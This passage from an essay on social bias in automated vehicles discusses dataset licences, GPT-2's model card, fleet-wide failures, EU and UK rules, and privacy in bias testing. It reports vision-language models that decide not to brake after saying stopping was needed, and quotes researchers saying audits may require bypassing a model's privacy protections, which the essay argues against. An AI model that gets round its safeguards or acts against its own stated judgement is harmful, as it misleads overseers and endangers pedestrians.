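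Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, because the 20 injuries in the example would include some caused by drunk or careless drivers. But neither aim mentions groups, so B could in principle satisfy both. The government could close this gap by adding a test of safety for each group to the principles.

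### What the makers warn about and what they license

Another argument for restrictions is that the people who made the data or model advised against using it this way. They presumably know its faults best, so a company that ignored their advice would be careless.

In the GPT-2 model card, quoted in Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, OpenAI advises against using the model in systems that interact with people unless those deploying it "first carry out a study of biases" relevant to their purpose. OpenAI also urged users to evaluate the model carefully, especially when using it in safety-critical applications or without fine-tuning.

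OpenAI's warning supports requiring a bias study before release. A company that studied the relevant biases before putting GPT-2 in a car would have followed OpenAI's advice. A ban would go further than that advice. The warning also has no legal force. OpenAI released GPT-2 under a modified MIT licence, which lets people use the software for almost any purpose.

A bigger obstacle for driving is OpenAI's statement in the model card that it doesn't support uses that require the generated text to be true. A planner acting on GPT-2's description of a street would need that description to be true, so OpenAI wouldn't support this use even if the model had no social bias.

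OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in bias between the two largest versions of GPT-2, and inferred that all versions need similar caution. This inference goes beyond the evidence, because the comparison left out the two smaller versions, and Vig and colleagues later found a stronger gender effect in larger versions. Caution with every version is still sensible.

Dataset licences restrict commercial use but contain no warning about bias, which is nearly the reverse of GPT-2's terms. ImageNet has its own terms. Scale AI's *Scale Nucleus Open Source Licenses* reproduces the terms for KITTI and BDD100K, and *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes the nuScenes terms, which also cover nuImages. Waymo (2025) sets out the terms for its Open Dataset.

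| Dataset or model | Who can use it free of charge | Use in a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | researchers and educators, non-commercially | not allowed |
| KITTI | anyone, non-commercially | not allowed |
| BDD100K | education, research and non-profit users | members of Berkeley DeepDrive, or by separate licence |
| nuScenes and nuImages | academics and start-ups | larger companies need a commercial licence |
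| Waymo Open Dataset | registered users, non-commercially | not allowed in any vehicle without a separate licence |
| GPT-2 | anyone | allowed |

Waymo's terms come closest to a real data ban, because they forbid anyone to use the dataset, or any model trained on it, to operate a vehicle or help operate one. But Waymo invites requests for other licences, including commercial ones, and companies can also license nuScenes and BDD100K commercially. Buying a licence doesn't change who is in the pictures, so the restrictions can't have much to do with bias. They protect the owners' commercial interests and, in ImageNet's case, probably exist because other people own the copyright in many of the images.

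Companies still have a moral reason to follow terms they have accepted. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, advise that "derivatives" of data obtained for research should stay in research, but what counts as a derivative is not obvious. Waymo's definition explicitly includes trained models, while ImageNet's terms mention only the database. A company that downloads a network someone else trained on ImageNet may never have accepted those terms, even though the network learned from the same pictures.

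Research-only licences can make it harder to hold companies to account. Waymo allows academic benchmarking with its dataset, but excludes any purpose directed even partly towards litigation or enforcement. A lawyer building a case for an injured child apparently could not use the images to measure how often a detector misses children, although an academic researcher could.

The strongest objection to restricting public datasets is that robotaxi companies mostly don't depend on them, because they have their own cars, sensors and footage. Motional (2026), the company behind nuScenes, selected 20,000 unusual situations from millions of miles of its own driving for a new dataset, nuReasoning. These situations include unusual pedestrian behaviour, roadworks at night and poor visibility. A ban on ImageNet or BDD100K would have little effect on a company with this much data. It would mainly affect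 researchers, and smaller firms that can't collect their own.

Owning the data doesn't make it representative, though. Motional's new dataset comes from four American cities and Singapore. A company's sensors can also affect who appears in its labels. The nuScenes team discarded any box with no lidar or radar points, reasoning that the object was probably hidden or far away. If both sensors miss a small or half-hidden person, that person disappears from the labels, and a test based on those labels won't count the miss. Fong and colleagues note the opposite problem for camera-only systems, which lose marks for missing objects that lidar or radar detected but the cameras couldn't see.

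A ban could also backfire. In the comparison of how positively models wrote about "us" and "them", Llama 2 had a larger gap than GPT-2. A developer who had to replace GPT-2 might therefore choose a more biased model, and would find out only by testing it.

### One flaw in every car

Cars with the same software make the same mistakes, unlike human drivers, whose mistakes vary from person to person. If a fleet's software fails to recognise wheelchair users, every car in the fleet is a danger to them.

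Copying a flaw across a fleet doesn't by itself increase the expected harm. Suppose one human driver in ten overlooks wheelchair users, and a fleet has a 10% chance of having software that always does. Over 1,000 crossings, a wheelchair user can expect about 100 dangerous encounters in either case. The actual number will probably be close to 100 with human drivers, but with the fleet it will be either 0 or 1,000. The argument for caution depends on how likely the fleet is to have the flaw and how long it would last before the company noticed.

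A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how cars in a fleet can fail together, though it had nothing to do with social bias. According to Slotkin, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and several cars stopped at the same junctions with their hazard lights on. The shared design caused many cars to stop at once, but it also made them stop safely. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night, and no car crashed.

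Shared software has an advantage here, because a company can correct every car with one update, while nobody can retrain a city's human drivers overnight. This is a good argument for monitoring, provided that someone is looking for the flaw. A wheelchair user whom a car fails to detect can't tell whether it was a single error or a fault in the whole fleet, so people need a way to report such incidents and the company has to look for patterns in them.

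A fault can also be copied before a car is built. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* lists about 10 million downloads of the smallest version in a month. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many people use it, but a fault in one popular model can reach many projects. Hugging Face warns that GPT-2's bias "will also affect all fine-tuned versions".

In the experiments with celebrity faces, fine-tuning usually overwrote the pretrained network's bias. This is the best objection to banning a model because of bias it learned in pretraining. But fine-tuning needs relevant examples, and public driving datasets have very few images of wheelchair users. A developer who relies on fine-tuning to remove a bias should have to show that it worked.

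### Pausing machines that act on stereotypes

Hundt and colleagues studied a simulated robot arm that chose faces in response to commands such as "pack the criminal block". They called on developers to pause, rework or even wind down methods that act out stereotypes until someone could show that the results were safe, effective and just. Developers would then have to prove that their machine was acceptable, rather than critics having to prove that it was harmful.

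Part of their argument doesn't depend on physical injury. A machine that picks out Black men as criminals demeans them even if nobody gets hurt. A car that regularly drove past disabled people while stopping for others would demean them in a similar way, whatever its crash record.

This demand would be too broad if it applied to every automated car. No test has shown that a car on the road treats pedestrians according to stereotypes, and a classical planner that uses positions and speeds has no obvious way to do so. The demand could also be impossible to satisfy, because people disagree about what is just, as the example with two groups shows. A pause until everyone agreed would never end, and Slotkin's objection would fully apply to it.

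A narrower pause is much easier to defend. The vision-language models in FairYield usually output a decision not to stop, even after answering that stopping was necessary. Keeping these models from making braking decisions on their own would cause no extra deaths, because they would be dangerous to everybody. The case would be harder to make for a future model that braked better than human drivers but still favoured some pedestrians, which would present a choice like the one about System B.

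### European rules on training data

A law could also set standards for training data without banning any particular dataset. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act does this for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could affect people's health and safety. The European driving audit, which found roughly 1% children and almost no wheelchair users, would be directly relevant to such a requirement.

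But Article 10 does not apply directly to cars. In the original text, reproduced by ETO AGORA, only a handful of the Act's articles apply to vehicles and other products covered by certain older safety laws. Cars in the EU instead need type approval, in which an authority checks a design before the manufacturer can sell the car. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, expects AI rules written specifically for cars to follow.

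The Act added a paragraph to the EU's vehicle-safety regulation, quoted in DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*. Under that paragraph, the requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when officials write detailed rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 10, so officials have to consider data quality, but they don't have to copy the article or require separate results for children.

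The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that the EU amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect in 2028. As worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the reform applies a few more articles to vehicles, but not Article 10.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, gives engineers more specific guidance. It covers the whole life of a dataset, from deciding what the data must contain to checking that it does. The specification is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A company following it would have to set requirements for data on children if it had identified failure to detect children as a hazard, but it might not identify that hazard.

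### Testing groups without labelling strangers

To compare how a car treats different groups, someone has to record who belongs to each group. Many people would object to a company labelling strangers in the street by race, religion or disability. They could reasonably worry that the company would keep the labels, or that the police would ask for them. This is the strongest objection to testing how a car treats each group, because the test could harm the people it is meant to protect.

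Dataset builders already remove some of the information that a test would need. Fong and colleagues describe how the nuScenes team blurred faces and number plates, using a detector set to blur too much rather than too little. For nuImages, the team also reviewed the 1,000 images with the largest pedestrian boxes and removed about 50 because the people were so close to the camera. These measures are reasonable, but blurring makes it harder for annotators to judge age or skin tone, and the removed images were among the easiest to label.

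Automatic blurring can also protect some groups less than others. In FHIBE's tests, face detectors worked better for some groups than for others, and which groups these were depended on the detector. If the detector used for nuScenes had similar gaps, some groups would be more likely to have their faces left visible. The nuScenes team tuned its detector to find nearly every face and offers a form for reporting any it missed, which should keep the number of visible faces small.

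A model's privacy protections can also hinder bias audits. In FairYield's image test, GPT-4o's protections led it to refuse to guess pedestrians' characteristics. Yoldas and colleagues conclude that auditing for bias "may require bypassing model protections". Bypassing them would be a bad general solution, since the same bypass could help someone sort strangers by religion.

It also isn't always necessary. The refusal blocked the image test only because the model had to supply the labels. In the text test, the researchers wrote the pedestrian's characteristics into the scene, and GPT-4o answered. An auditor could do the same with images by using photographs of people who had described themselves and agreed to the test, as FHIBE's subjects did. The model would then only have to decide whether to stop.

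Getting consent makes a test more expensive, at roughly $74 an image for FHIBE, but a release test needs far fewer images than training does. Volunteers can also cross a closed track at a safe distance from the car, and dummies can replace them in the most dangerous situations. For many safety questions, the tester doesn't need sensitive information. A person's height, walking speed and use of a wheelchair or cane may affect detection more than a medical diagnosis does.

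Monitoring after release raises a harder privacy problem than a release test. Britain's Act already requires the government to monitor how automated vehicles perform and to publish regular reports. To break those results down by race or disability, a company would need to classify passers-by who never agreed to it, or collect such details from the people its cars injure. Injured people can be asked, but they are few, and the earlier calculation shows that a few injuries can reveal little. A company could label a small sample of its footage and keep only the totals, but it would still have labelled some people without their consent. It therefore makes sense to learn as much as possible from volunteers before release.
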